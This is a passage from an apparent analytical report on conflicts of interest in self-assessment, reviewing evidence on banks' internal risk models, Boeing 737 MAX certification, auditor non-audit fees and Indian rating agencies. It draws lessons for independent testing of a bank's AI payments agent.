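By this rough calculation, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, or 76% more than they held against the unsecured part of these loans. Behn and colleagues point out that the understatement is worst among the safest loans, where lowering the estimate slightly saves the most capital. But honest errors would produce some of this pattern. Sorting loans by the reported estimate puts loans whose risk a bank accidentally underestimated into the safest group, which accounts for €24.4 billion of the shortfall. The comparison of two banks' estimates for the same company doesn't have this problem, so it is stronger evidence.

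The problem was mostly in new loans. Estimates for loans made in the year after the reform understated 2009 defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more than estimates for loans made in the year before. Banks don't seem to have lowered their old estimates, since an existing loan's estimated default probability didn't change significantly when it moved to the new system. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks may have stopped feeding unfavourable "soft" information, such as doubts about a borrower's managers, into models that supervisors had already approved. They say explicitly that their paper is not about fraud.

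They also consider several innocent explanations:

- The recession could have caught the models out, since they rely on past data. But the gap lasted through the recovery, and the loans still waiting for approval didn't show it.
- Banks might have moved their most flattering models first. But supervisors approved the better models first, and those models were in fact slightly better at telling good borrowers from bad.
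- The bank with the most optimistic view of a borrower may be the one that wins the loan, in which case the estimates would be too low without anyone intending it. Behn and colleagues can't rule this out. Their main reply is the higher interest rates, which they had to infer from company accounts for a fairly small sample.
- Supervisors' rules might have stopped banks from correcting their models. But the mismatch between reported risk and actual losses was worse where banks had more discretion, although there was too little data for a firm test.

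Supervisors had approved all these models, and Behn and colleagues suggest why they may have missed the problem. The supervisors examined models one at a time, had hundreds to get through, and couldn't see the interest rates. The large banks may also have had too much influence over them.

### Fifteen banks and the same loans

In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2014) studied large loans that several banks had made jointly in the United States. They measured how far each bank's reported default probability for the borrower was from the median for that loan, using data on 15 banks and 7,569 borrowers between 2010 and 2013.

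Some banks were consistently more optimistic than others. One reported default probabilities that averaged 25% below the median, while another's averaged 69% above it. Banks with less capital, which had the most to gain from low estimates, tended to be more optimistic. A capital ratio one percentage point lower was associated with estimates about 0.07 percentage points lower. Across whole portfolios, the gap between banks with low and high capital reached about one percentage point.

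Plosser and Santos followed each bank over time and found that the same bank reported lower risk when its own capital was lower. This comparison tested whether the link between low capital and low reported risk came from differences between banks, since a bank that tolerates risk might sincerely see less danger in a loan and also choose to hold less capital. Another possibility is that banks with little capital join only the loans they think others have overrated as risks. The link persisted after the researchers allowed for how many of the available loans each bank joined, and it was even stronger among the banks that arranged the loans, which have less freedom to pick. Incompetence would make estimates inaccurate, but there is no obvious reason why it would make them too low.

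The study can't show whose estimates were right, because the benchmark is other banks' estimates, not actual defaults. On average only 2.4 banks reported an estimate for each loan, so the median is also an unreliable benchmark. Some banks were still in a trial period, when their estimates didn't yet affect their capital, though they already had a reason to develop models that would later give low estimates.

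The two studies disagree about where the bias is greatest. In Germany it was greatest among the safest loans, while in the United States its link with low capital was strongest among the riskiest. Both teams explain their result by the same feature of the capital formula, which is steeper for safe loans than for risky ones. German banks saved the most per unit of understatement on safe loans, while American banks had to understate more on risky loans to save the same amount. Because this incentive can explain either pattern, neither pattern strongly confirms it. The evidence that banks report less risk when they benefit from doing so is much stronger than the evidence about which loans they choose.

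### What changed when a more distant supervisor took over

In November 2014 the European Central Bank (ECB) took over supervision of the eurozone's largest banks from national authorities, while smaller banks stayed with their national supervisors. *Supranational Supervision* (Haselmann, Singla and Vig, 2022) uses the smaller banks as a comparison group, again looking at German banks that had lent to the same company.

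Before the ECB took over supervision, the larger banks reported risk weights 8.2 percentage points lower than smaller banks did for the same borrower, yet had higher losses on those loans. A risk weight is the share of a loan that counts when a bank works out its minimum capital. After the ECB took over, the larger banks' risk weights rose by about 7 points compared with the smaller banks', and the favourable treatment disappeared. With a minimum capital requirement of 8%, that rise adds about €0.56 of capital per €100 lent. The banks, the models and the written rules were largely the same, so the supervisor's closeness to the bank seems to have mattered a good deal.

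Under the new supervisor, however, the spread of the large banks' estimates narrowed by 6% relative to the smaller banks', and for safer loans the models got worse at identifying borrowers who would default. Haselmann and colleagues conclude that the ECB treats banks more equally but knows less about them. In DeAngelo's terms, greater distance made the supervisor more willing to act on a fault but possibly less able to find one. An outside assessor of the bank's payments agent could well face the same trade-off.

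The ECB then reviewed the models itself. Its *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) describes 200 investigations at 65 banks, which produced more than 5,800 findings, about 30% of them serious. A bank's capital requirement depends on its risk-weighted assets, the total of its loans and other assets after each is multiplied by its risk weight. The corrections and model changes that followed were expected to raise the risk-weighted assets covered by the investigated models by 12%, or about €275 billion. At the 8% minimum, the banks would need roughly €22 billion more capital.

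Not all of these findings reflect self-serving error. The ECB attributes some of them to unclear rules or to differences in how countries interpreted the rules, and it concluded that banks could go on using their models. In *Severity over quantity*, Beyer and Kund studied 267 inspections after which supervisors made a bank hold more capital until it fixed a fault. A few severe faults, mostly in how banks handled their data, accounted for most of the extra capital, and the number of faults hardly mattered. They also cite supervisory data suggesting that a sizeable share of models don't underestimate risk. Some banks deliberately add a safety margin to their estimates.

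### Who may validate a bank's model

Banks have an internal safeguard called model validation, which means checking that a model works before relying on it and at intervals afterwards. From 2011, US supervisors' guidance addressed self-review by saying that a model's validators should generally be people who neither built nor use it. It addressed self-interest by saying that they should generally have no stake in whether the model passes.

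On 17 April 2026 the supervisors replaced that guidance with a looser version. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* still calls for "effective challenge" by experts who have the standing to get a model changed, but they need only "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity". According to the new guidance, the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on how the bank organises its risk management. It does mention that clear roles can help with conflicts of interest between the groups that develop and validate models.

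There is some case for putting rigour ahead of structure, because a separate validation department that doesn't understand the model gives little protection, and a small bank may have only two people who understand it. But a supervisor can check an organisation chart much more easily than rigour. The German results also suggest that skilled people with good models will still produce convenient estimates when their employer gains from them.

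The new guidance is not binding. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect it to be relevant mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly, so the bank with the payments agent has to decide for itself what controls the agent needs and who should test them. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the national bank supervisor's bulletin announcing the change, said the agencies planned to seek public comment on banks' use of AI, including agents.

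The ECB still expects a bank's organisational structure to guarantee the independence of the people who validate its models. When it reviewed how banks govern their models, it found some banks whose structure did not. It recorded 45 outright breaches, 14 of which concerned validation, more than any other topic.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high.

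The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft, but Boeing employees had done much of the checking. US law lets the FAA delegate this work to manufacturers. A unit of Boeing employees, known as authorised representatives, judged on the FAA's behalf whether parts of the design met FAA regulations. Boeing selected and paid them, and they reported to Boeing managers.

After an 18-month investigation by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the committee's Democratic majority staff wrote *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The report blames faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, secrecy among its managers and very poor FAA oversight. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* adds that, according to the report, Boeing rushed the aircraft because it was competing with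 Airbus.

One assumption was that pilots would react to an unwanted MCAS activation within four seconds, as federal guidelines supposed. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing didn't tell the FAA or its customers. According to Business Jet Traveler, the committee called this inexcusable but acknowledged that Boeing had no duty to share the information. Unlike the bank's engineers, who never thought of the forged email, Boeing had found the problem in its own test, so by then its failure was one of reporting.

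The authorised representatives didn't fill that gap. In 2016 one of them raised concerns inside Boeing but didn't pass them on to the FAA, and Boeing didn't change the design enough to address them. The committee also obtained a Boeing survey from that year in which 39% of the representatives who replied said they had perceived undue pressure. The pressure also reached the FAA, where managers sometimes decided in Boeing's favour after their own inspectors had recommended otherwise.

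The Department of Transportation's inspector general reached similar conclusions about the oversight, which matters because a partisan committee has its own reasons to find fault. Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*, reports that failures at the FAA led it to miss the flaws in the new flight-control system in 2015 and 2016. The FAA's (2022) summary of the inspector general's work says the agency did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments until after the first crash. AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues* reports what is perhaps the most worrying finding, that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, so stricter compliance with the existing rules would not necessarily have caught the problem.

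There is still a good case for delegation. A new airliner takes thousands of engineers years to design, and the engineers who built its flight controls understand them best. The FAA would need a huge staff to repeat their work, and would have to compete with manufacturers to hire it. Delegation is also nearly universal in the industry, and air travel has become extremely safe under it. HSToday, reporting on another of the inspector general's reviews, notes the FAA's historically excellent safety record.

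That record is better evidence for delegation in general than for the arrangement at Boeing, because Boeing's company-run unit dated only from 2009. For decades before that, the FAA had appointed individual engineers at manufacturers and supervised them directly. Aviation also has independent investigators who examine every serious accident, so a manufacturer that certifies a bad design will probably be found out. By contrast, a bank whose payments agent sends money to a fraudster may never tell anyone.

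Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve new members of a manufacturer's certification unit and assign them FAA advisers. The company faces civil penalties if its managers interfere with the unit's work. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including how systems such as MCAS can fail. The FAA may not delegate decisions about critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave.

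The last of these is an unusually precise remedy for self-review. The people who know the aircraft still do most of the testing, but an outsider must examine the assumptions behind the tests. For the payments agent, someone outside the team would review the team's list of ways a supplier might send new bank details.

The rules on interference have worked less well. The Act also set up an expert panel, which reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its unit and reduced the opportunities for retaliation. But managers could still punish a representative through salary decisions or the rankings that determine who gets furloughed. A separate testing team inside the bank would have the same weakness if the head of payments had any say over its members' pay.

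### The accusations against Delve

Delve sells software that helps companies prepare for security and compliance audits. In March 2026 it faced accusations that it had drafted auditors' conclusions in advance, which it denied. The dispute is not evidence that any particular audit was unsound, but it raises the question of how much of an auditor's report someone else may write, which matters for audits of AI agents.

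In a common type of security audit, the company under audit writes the description of its own system, and software can reasonably fill in much of that from a template. The tests and opinion, however, should be the auditor's own work. Suppose a bank hires a firm to get its payments agent through an audit, and the firm writes "we tested the approval limit and found no exceptions" before anyone has tested it. If the auditor signs without doing the test, the report carries an independent auditor's name, but its conclusion comes from a firm hired to obtain a pass. The bank would in effect have assessed itself, and its customers could not tell from the certificate. They would need to see the auditor's own record of what it tested, when, and with what result.

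### Why failures can't give a failure rate

Officials investigated Boeing and Enron at length because something had gone badly wrong. Investigators with legal powers can obtain internal emails and surveys that researchers would not otherwise see, and can trace how an engineer's warning failed to reach the regulator who needed it. These details are useful for designing safeguards. But nobody examines the certification of an aircraft that has had no serious problems in the same depth, so these cases provide almost no evidence of how often self-assessment fails.

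Suppose 1,000 companies test their own agents and 20 of them later suffer serious losses. An investigator who studies only those 20 will find a conflict of interest in every one, but the other 980 had the same conflict. To learn whether self-assessment made losses more likely, the investigator has to compare the 2% failure rate with the rate for similar agents that outsiders tested. If both rates are 2%, self-assessment did no measurable harm.

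The German banking study is more informative because it has a comparison group and covers loans that caused no trouble as well as those that defaulted. It measures how much banks understated risk when they gained from doing so, but it doesn't measure how many banks would have failed as a result. A similar study of AI agents would need test results from both deployers and outsiders for many agents, and records of what happened after each agent went into use.

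## Studies of non-audit fees and audit quality

Researchers have studied far more audits than bank models, but audits are harder to judge. They can check a bank model against actual loan defaults, but they can't see what an auditor found and left out of the report. In most studies, they therefore treat something visible, such as an odd figure in the accounts, as a sign of a poor audit, and test whether it is more common at companies that buy other services from their auditor.

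*The impact of auditor-provided non-audit services on audit quality* (Quick, Sánchez Toledano and Sánchez Toledano, 2023) reviews 124 studies on the subject published between 1985 and 2022. Only five date from before 2000, because few countries then required companies to disclose what they paid their auditors for non-audit work. Australia has required this since 1971 and the UK since 1991, and US companies began reporting the fees in early 2001.

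A typical study fits an equation like this to data on many companies:

sign of a poor audit = a + b × non-audit fees + c × client's size + d × client's performance + other factors + error

The coefficient b shows how the indicator of a poor audit changes as fees rise, among companies of similar size and performance. The equation includes the other terms because large companies buy more consulting and also have more complicated accounts. Without those terms, the effects of complicated accounts could be mistaken for effects of consulting.

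Studies also differ in how they measure fees. The most common measure is the fee ratio, the share of a client's payments to its auditor that goes to non-audit services. At Enron in 2000 it was about 52%. A small company that pays $100,000 for its audit and $300,000 for advice has a ratio of 75%, but losing that client would barely affect a large audit firm's revenue. *Non-audit service fees and financial reporting quality* (Habib, 2012) argues that researchers concerned about financial dependence should look at total fees instead.

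### Signs of a poor audit

| Sign | Why it might show a poor audit | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| No qualified opinion | The auditor accepted accounts it should have objected to | Most companies with a clean opinion deserve it |
| No going-concern opinion | The auditor didn't warn that the client might fail | The auditor's advice may have improved the client's chances, and a warning can itself cause a failure |
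| Large discretionary accruals | Management used its accounting choices to change reported profit | Models can't reliably tell manipulation from unusual but honest business |
| Profit that just meets a forecast | Management may have nudged it over the line | The company may have earned the profit, or put off real spending, which an auditor can't prevent |
| Restatement (a later correction of published accounts) | The auditor passed accounts that were materially wrong | Restatements are rare, and errors that nobody finds or admits never appear |
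| Weak share-price reaction to profits | Investors don't trust the audited figures | It measures what investors believe, not what the auditor did |

Accruals are the difference between a company's profit and the cash it took in. If a company delivers $10 million of goods in December and its customers will pay in March, the sale counts towards this year's profit, minus an allowance for customers who never pay. Management chooses the allowance, and researchers can't see whether the choice was honest. They therefore use a statistical model to predict the accruals that a company with similar sales growth and equipment would normally have, and call any accruals beyond the prediction discretionary. If the model predicts accruals worth 4% of the company's assets and the company reports 7%, the extra 3% is discretionary.

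That 3% could come from manipulation, a long construction contract or an error in the model. Accruals also reverse, so a new finance chief who writes off too much in the first year will automatically report higher profits later, and the model may flag those later years as suspicious.

Restatements are probably the best of these signs. Quick and colleagues cite a survey in which auditors and investors called restatements the best public indicator of a poor audit. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng reached a similar conclusion when they checked the usual measures against allegations of deficient auditing. But restatements have a weakness for studying independence, because someone has to admit the error, and an auditor that is too close to its client might help the client avoid doing so.

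### The dispute over accruals

Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) started the modern argument with *The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management*, which used the first US fee disclosures. They found that companies paying higher non-audit fees had larger discretionary accruals and more often reported small earnings surprises, while companies paying higher audit fees had smaller accruals and reported such surprises less often. In the working-paper version, *The Relation Between Auditor's Fees for Non-audit Services and Earnings Quality*, Johnson, Nelson and Frankel (2002) used documents filed between 5 February and 15 June 2001. They found, more specifically, that companies paying higher non-audit fees were more likely to just meet or beat analysts' forecasts, but found no such link for other earnings targets.

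According to Habib, the drafters of Sarbanes-Oxley relied on this research. It fitted what the public had just learned about Enron, but its findings didn't hold up well. A year later, Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003), in *Do nonaudit services compromise auditor independence?*, repeated the tests but adjusted for each company's performance. A fast-growing company often has high accruals, because it records sales before customers pay for them, and it may also hire more consultants. Without the adjustment, the consulting can appear to cause accruals that came from growth.

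After the adjustment, Ashbaugh and colleagues no longer found a link between non-audit fees and accruals that raised profits. They also found no significant link between the fees and meeting forecasts. According to the summary by Quick and colleagues, companies with higher non-audit fees still had larger accruals when those that lowered profits were counted along with those that raised them. This is weaker evidence of flattering accounts, though a company can also understate profit in a good year to save some for a bad one.

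Later studies of accruals had conflicting results. Chung and Kallapur (2003) and Reynolds and colleagues (2004) found no link between non-audit fees and accruals in the United States. Larcker and Richardson (2004) found worse accruals at companies with a high fee ratio, but better ones at companies that mattered more to their auditor. In the UK, Ferguson and colleagues (2004) linked non-audit fees to worse accruals, while Antle and colleagues (2006) linked them to better ones. Rick Antle had also co-written the accounting profession's 1997 defence of joint services.

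Politics may have affected what got published. Journals seldom print replications or studies that find no effect, but several refutations of Frankel and colleagues appeared in leading journals. Habib quotes the accounting scholar Jere Francis, who thought the "accounting establishment was upset" by the original study and that some academics sympathised. Quick and colleagues worry about the more usual bias, in which researchers try different tests until one produces a significant result. The first bias would favour studies that find no effect and the second would favour studies that find one, and nobody knows which has been stronger.

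### Going-concern opinions

A going-concern opinion comes directly from the auditor, so studying it avoids the problems of modelling accruals. The client also has a reason to resist it, because it makes borrowing harder. If consulting fees make auditors more lenient, auditors who earn more of them should issue fewer of these opinions.

DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, found no significant link between non-audit fees, audit fees or total fees and going-concern opinions, which warn that a company may not stay in business. The result held when they looked only at higher-than-expected fees, and when they allowed for fees and opinions influencing each other. Geiger and Rama (2003), in *Audit fees, nonaudit fees, and auditor reporting on stressed companies*, studied manufacturers in financial trouble and also found no link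 with non-audit fees. Companies that paid higher audit fees were more likely to get a warning, perhaps because auditors do more work on companies in danger.

Quick and colleagues list 19 studies of non-audit fees and going-concern opinions. Ten found no link, four found that auditors gave fewer going-concern warnings when non-audit fees were higher, and five found results that depended on the type of service, the auditor or the period. The 14 studies of qualified opinions are less reassuring, since six found fewer qualifications when non-audit fees were higher and six found no link.

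An auditor can issue fewer warnings and still be more accurate. In Australia, Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange found that auditors with higher non-audit fees gave fewer going-concern opinions, which warn that a client may fail, but also made fewer mistakes with them. Suppose two auditors each have 100 struggling clients, of which ten will fail. The first warns 40 clients, including nine of the ten, and so makes 32 mistakes (31 false alarms and one miss). The second warns 20, including eight of the ten, and makes 14 (12 false alarms and two misses). The second auditor is more accurate overall but misses one more failure, which is the mistake investors mind most. Regulators and accountants could each cite this auditor in support of their case.

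### Restatements, and what the auditor sold

*Auditor Independence, Non‐Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) examines whether it matters what the auditor sold, a question most fee studies can't answer. It uses a detailed breakdown of auditor fees to compare US companies that restated their accounts between 1995 and 2000 with similar companies that didn't.

| Service bought from the auditor | Link with restatements in Kinney and colleagues | Status under Sarbanes-Oxley |
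|---|---|---|
| Designing financial information systems | None | Banned |
| Internal audit | None | Banned |
| Tax services | Fewer restatements | Allowed if the audit committee approves |
| Unspecified services | Some sign of more restatements | Depends on the service |

Larger companies accounted for most of the significant results. Kinney and colleagues thought the tax result was consistent with a net benefit from using the auditor for tax work, presumably because tax advisers learn things that are useful in the audit. The result could also arise because careful companies spend more on tax advice.

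The breakdown matters because the size of a fee is a reasonable measure of self-interest but a poor measure of self-review. An auditor has more to lose if a bigger client leaves. But an assessor that charged the bank $5,000 to set the payment limits on its agent would find it just as awkward to criticise those limits as one that charged $500,000. A study that adds all consulting fees together can therefore miss a self-review problem.

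A better test is whether the accounts are worse in the area the auditor advised on. Quick and colleagues list studies with mixed results. Gaver and Paterson (2014) found weaker audits of insurers' loss reserves when the auditor also provided actuarial services, which help set those reserves. Carr and colleagues (2021) and Choudhary and colleagues (2022) found lower-quality tax figures at companies that bought tax services from their auditor. But Gleason and Mills (2011) found better tax reserves at such companies, and Prawitt and colleagues (2012) found less risk of misleading accounts when the external auditor also did internal audit work.

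Tax services therefore seem fairly safe for the accounts as a whole, but perhaps less so for the tax figures. This would make sense if the adviser learns about the whole company but misses problems in its own advice.

### Averaging the studies

Habib combined 42 studies in a meta-analysis, which converted their results to correlations and averaged them. A positive correlation means that higher non-audit fees went with worse financial reporting.

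| Measure | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Earnings management, measured by discretionary accruals | 0.011 |
| Audit opinions | 0.033 |
| Conservatism (how promptly accounts recognise bad news) | −0.03 |
| Restatements | −0.03 |
| Investors' reactions | 0.04 |
| All 42 studies | 0.02 |

The overall figure is statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.014 to 0.026, but it is tiny. When Habib replaced the fee ratio with total fees, the figure fell to 0.009 and was no longer significant. The accruals figure is also doubtful, because Habib treats it as significant even though its interval just includes zero. Only two studies looked at conservatism.

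Habib concluded that regulators may have overreacted, but a tiny correlation can still matter when the outcome is rare. Suppose auditors miss a serious error at 10 of every 1,000 companies with low non-audit fees and at 15 of every 1,000 with high ones. The risk is 50% higher at the companies with high fees, but the correlation between high fees and missed errors is only about 0.02. "Negligible" is therefore too strong a word for the correlation. Most of Habib's studies didn't measure anything so clear-cut, so the example doesn't show that consulting raises the risk by 50%.

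The results behind the average also differed widely, varying about three times as much as the statistical test for consistency allowed. Habib attributed this mainly to the mixture of measures, but sorting the studies by measure explained only about 14% of the variation. The rest was between studies that used the same kind of measure.

Habib found five other studies but left them out of the average because they reported their results in an unsuitable form or measured fees differently. Quick and colleagues list three of the five as finding harm in at least some circumstances. Including them might have raised the average slightly.

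### Future fees, distraction and goodwill

Causholli, Chambers and Payne (2014) separated the harm that selling consulting may do to an audit from the benefit of what the auditor learns through the work. They looked at consulting that clients bought later, which couldn't yet have taught the auditor anything. If companies that go on to buy more consulting have worse accounts now, the auditor's extra knowledge can't be masking the harm, and the hope of new business is a plausible cause.

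Research summarised by Quick and colleagues found signs that the prospect of future non-audit fees weakened audits before Sarbanes-Oxley. The signs appeared in discretionary accruals and in classification shifting, where a company moves ordinary costs into one-off "special items" to make its core business look more profitable. The link disappeared after the Act. Future fees were not significantly linked to going-concern opinions or restatements, so the hope of more work may have affected matters of judgement more than outright errors. In Spain, Castillo-Merino and colleagues (2020) found more restatements at companies that later bought other consulting from their auditor, but not at those that bought tax or audit-related services.

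This method can miss incentives because researchers see the fees an auditor later earned, not the fees it hoped for. An auditor that compromised its judgement to win a contract but didn't get it would count as having no incentive. The idea still applies well to the bank's payments agent. An outside tester with no consulting income from the bank today may look independent, but it may have already sent the head of payments a proposal for next year.

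Other recent work suggests that consulting can harm audits even without a conflict of interest. Beardsley, Imdieke and Omer (2021) studied whole audit offices rather than single clients. When an office concentrated more on non-audit services, its audit clients restated their financial statements more often and scored worse on a measure of misstatement risk, though their discretionary accruals and record of meeting forecasts were no worse. The paper's explanation is that selling advice distracts an office from auditing. Banning firms from advising the companies they audit wouldn't prevent this, since an office could sell the same advice to other companies.

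Some researchers have looked for harm where auditors have the most discretion. Shipman (2014), in *Do Non-Audit Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, studied goodwill, the amount a company pays for another business beyond the value of its identifiable assets. If the business does badly, the buyer has to write the goodwill down, but the timing depends on management's forecasts. Carcello and colleagues (2020) found that higher non-audit fees were associated with poorer audit quality in these write-downs.

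### What investors believe

Evidence about independence in appearance is more consistent. Researchers often measure it by how strongly a share price responds to unexpected profit. If two companies beat their forecasts by the same amount and one share price rises less, investors may have less faith in that company's accounts. Krishnan and colleagues (2005) and Francis and Ke (2006) found weaker responses in the United States when non-audit fees were higher. In Habib's meta-analysis, fees were linked more strongly to investors' reactions than to any other measure, but the link was still small (0.04).

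Frankel and colleagues found that companies with higher non-audit fees lost slightly in share value on the day they disclosed the fees. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices*, the researchers called this "modest evidence" that investors wanted compensation for the extra risk. Ashbaugh and colleagues also tested the market's reaction and got a different result.

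Ghosh, Kallapur and Moon (2009) found that investors did not respond less to earnings at companies with a high fee ratio, but did respond less at companies whose non-audit fees were large relative to the audit firm's total revenue. Investors may therefore care more about how much the auditor depends on a client than about how that client divides its spending between audit and non-audit services, which fits DeAngelo's argument.

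Share prices are only a rough measure, though, because companies disclose their fees alongside a lot of other information, and a company that needs expensive advice may have problems that worry investors regardless of who audits it. Andersen's clients are a useful test because investors had unusually good reason to worry about consulting. Chaney and Philipich (2002) found that Andersen clients with high non-audit fees did no worse on the stock market than its other clients.

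Quick and colleagues conclude that investors mostly believe in a harm that researchers can't clearly find. They therefore think bans can be justified as a way to improve confidence in audits, but not as a way to improve the audits themselves. They also suggest regulators could try to educate the public instead. That would be sensible if the investors were wrong, but researchers' failure to find clear harm doesn't prove that they are.

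### Why studies might miss the harm

Companies choose their auditors and decide how much advice to buy from them, and this can distort the results in either direction. A cautious board may keep its accounts in good order and also avoid buying consulting from its auditor, which would make consulting look more harmful than it is. But an audit firm may refuse to advise clients it thinks are dishonest, which would leave it consulting for its safest clients and hide any harm from the consulting. Controlling for size and profit doesn't solve the problem, because caution and honesty don't appear in the accounts.

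Poor measures also make real differences look small. Suppose consulting raises the share of companies that manipulate their profits from 10% to 15%, and a model flags 60% of the manipulators but also 20% of honest companies. The model will flag 24% of the companies without consulting and 26% of those with it, so a 50% increase in manipulation will appear as an increase of about 8% in flagged companies.

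A result of zero may also reflect two effects that cancel out, if consulting makes auditors better at finding faults but less willing to report them. Most fee studies measure only the net effect. That net effect might also vary with the amount of consulting, if a little informs the auditor and a lot makes it dependent on the client. A linear model could then miss both effects.

The threat of lawsuits may keep auditors honest even when they earn non-audit fees. *Non-audit services and auditor independence in stable and unstable economic conditions* (Ahmed, Dhull and Kent, 2022) studied financially troubled Australian companies from 2005 to 2014. It found that non-audit fees impaired auditors' independence in stable conditions but not in unstable ones, a difference Ahmed and colleagues attribute mainly to the higher risk of litigation. This is plausible, but regulation was also tighter in the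 unstable period, so it is hard to tell which made auditors more careful.

Timing also limits the evidence. *Auditor Fees and Going-Concern Reporting Decisions on Bankrupt Companies* (Read, 2015) found no significant link between fees and going-concern warnings at 203 US companies that went bankrupt between 2002 and 2013. The law banned several kinds of consulting for nearly all of that period, so the result provides little evidence about the services Congress considered most dangerous. Older studies cover those services, but from a time when audit firms worked under different rules.

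The bans don't explain every failure to find harm. Koh, Rajgopal and Srinivasan used US fee data from 1978 to 1980, long before the bans, and found no sign that consulting made accounts worse. Most UK studies find harm, while most from the United States, Australia and New Zealand don't. Quick and colleagues can't say why, because nearly every study covers only one country.

### Rating agencies that sell other services

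The effect of non-audit fees on audit quality is hard to study, mainly because a company normally has one auditor, so researchers can't see what a different auditor would have said about the same accounts. Researchers can make this comparison for credit ratings, because several agencies often rate the same company. In 2010 India's securities regulator also made rating agencies disclose which rated companies bought other services from them, such as risk management advice.

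*Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest* (Baghai and Becker, 2018) uses these disclosures to compare the ratings a company received in the same year from agencies that sold it other services and agencies that didn't. The data cover 7,083 companies from 2010 to 2015, of which 473 bought such services at some point.

Companies that bought other services from a rating agency had ratings about three notches higher than other companies in the same industry. A notch is one step on the rating scale, such as from A to A+. Most of that gap arose because safer companies buy more of these services, not because of bias. Such purchases appeared in 31% of observations of companies with the top rating, AAA, compared with under 1% of observations below investment grade. When Baghai and Becker compared agencies rating the same company, the gap fell to 0.3 notches. A simple comparison of clients can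 therefore be badly misleading, and the controls in a typical audit study might remove only some of the error.

The average gap of 0.3 notches is modest, but the gap was larger where a higher rating was more valuable to the company. Indian rules and contracts often require a rating of at least AA− or BBB−. Among companies whose agencies disagreed, and which were rated just below one of these thresholds by an agency that sold them no other services, the agency that did sell them other services gave a rating about one notch higher. Baghai and Becker advise caution about this result because they chose these companies partly by their ratings. Ratings also rose with the amount a company paid for other services.

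Baghai and Becker used defaults to test whether agencies gave higher ratings to companies that bought their other services because they knew those companies better. If the higher ratings had been right, these companies should have defaulted as often as others with the same rating. Instead, they were about one percentage point more likely to default in the following year, compared with an average default rate of 3.8%. The gap appears much larger among risky companies, at around 12 points, but that estimate is unreliable because very few of them bought other services.

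This rules out the explanations that the agencies had discovered hidden strengths or that their advice had made the companies safer, because these companies should then have defaulted less often. But it doesn't prove that agencies sold good ratings. Companies might have learned from the consultants how to satisfy the agency's models, as Baghai and Becker acknowledge. A company might also buy services from whichever agency already had the most favourable view of it. If that view was too favourable, the company would have both a higher rating and a higher risk of default, even if the fee had no influence. Payments in the previous year also predicted higher ratings, which fits the idea that the payments came before the favourable view, but an agency can stay too optimistic for years.

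The agencies had separated their businesses in the way firms often recommend. Specialised subsidiaries provided the other services, and firewalls were supposed to keep commercial relationships from influencing the analysts. According to Business Standard, the agencies say these firewalls mean the conflict doesn't apply to them. The ratings suggest otherwise, whichever explanation is right, because the pattern appeared despite the separate subsidiaries. Companies were also subject to public disclosure throughout the study, so the bias may have been larger before disclosure began.

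The Indian evidence is a reason not to take much comfort from the audit studies about independence in fact. Researchers found a bias by comparing two opinions of the same company and then seeing what happened to it, which audit studies can rarely do. Assessors of AI agents are also more like rating agencies than auditors in some important ways, since few rules stop them from selling other services and a vendor can go to several of them. If two firms tested the same payments agent and only one also advised the bank, a researcher could compare their reports and later check them against the bank's losses.

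There is reason to protect independence in appearance even before that research is done. If a visible consulting contract leads a bank's customers to discount an honest report, a vendor with a sound agent gets less value from the certificate it paid for.

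## What separation rules and fee caps changed

Most fee studies compare companies that chose how much advice to buy from their auditor. A new rule forces some companies to buy less. If their audits then improve more than audits at companies the rule barely affected, it is harder to attribute the difference to cautious boards or selective auditors, since both existed before the rule.

Economists call this comparison difference-in-differences:

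effect of the rule = change at affected companies − change at unaffected companies

Suppose 8% of the companies that bought a lot of consulting had to restate their accounts before a ban, and 5% did afterwards. Among companies that bought little, the rate fell from 6% to 4%. The ban's estimated effect is a drop of one percentage point, because the other two points of the decline would probably have happened anyway. This estimate assumes that without the ban, both groups' rates would have changed by the same amount. Researchers can't check that directly, but they can see whether the rates moved together in earlier years.

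### Why Sarbanes-Oxley is hard to read

When Congress banned several kinds of consulting in 2002, it also created a board to inspect audit firms, required fully independent audit committees at listed companies, and threatened executives with prison for knowingly certifying false accounts. From late 2004, auditors of larger companies also had to report on their clients' internal controls. Andersen had just collapsed when Congress acted, and that alone must have frightened its rivals.

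Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, found that companies increasingly used accounting choices to manage their profits until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and did so less afterward. But companies also began to manage profits more through real decisions, such as cutting research spending to reach a target, which an auditor can't object to. The study can't show which part of the Act caused either change.

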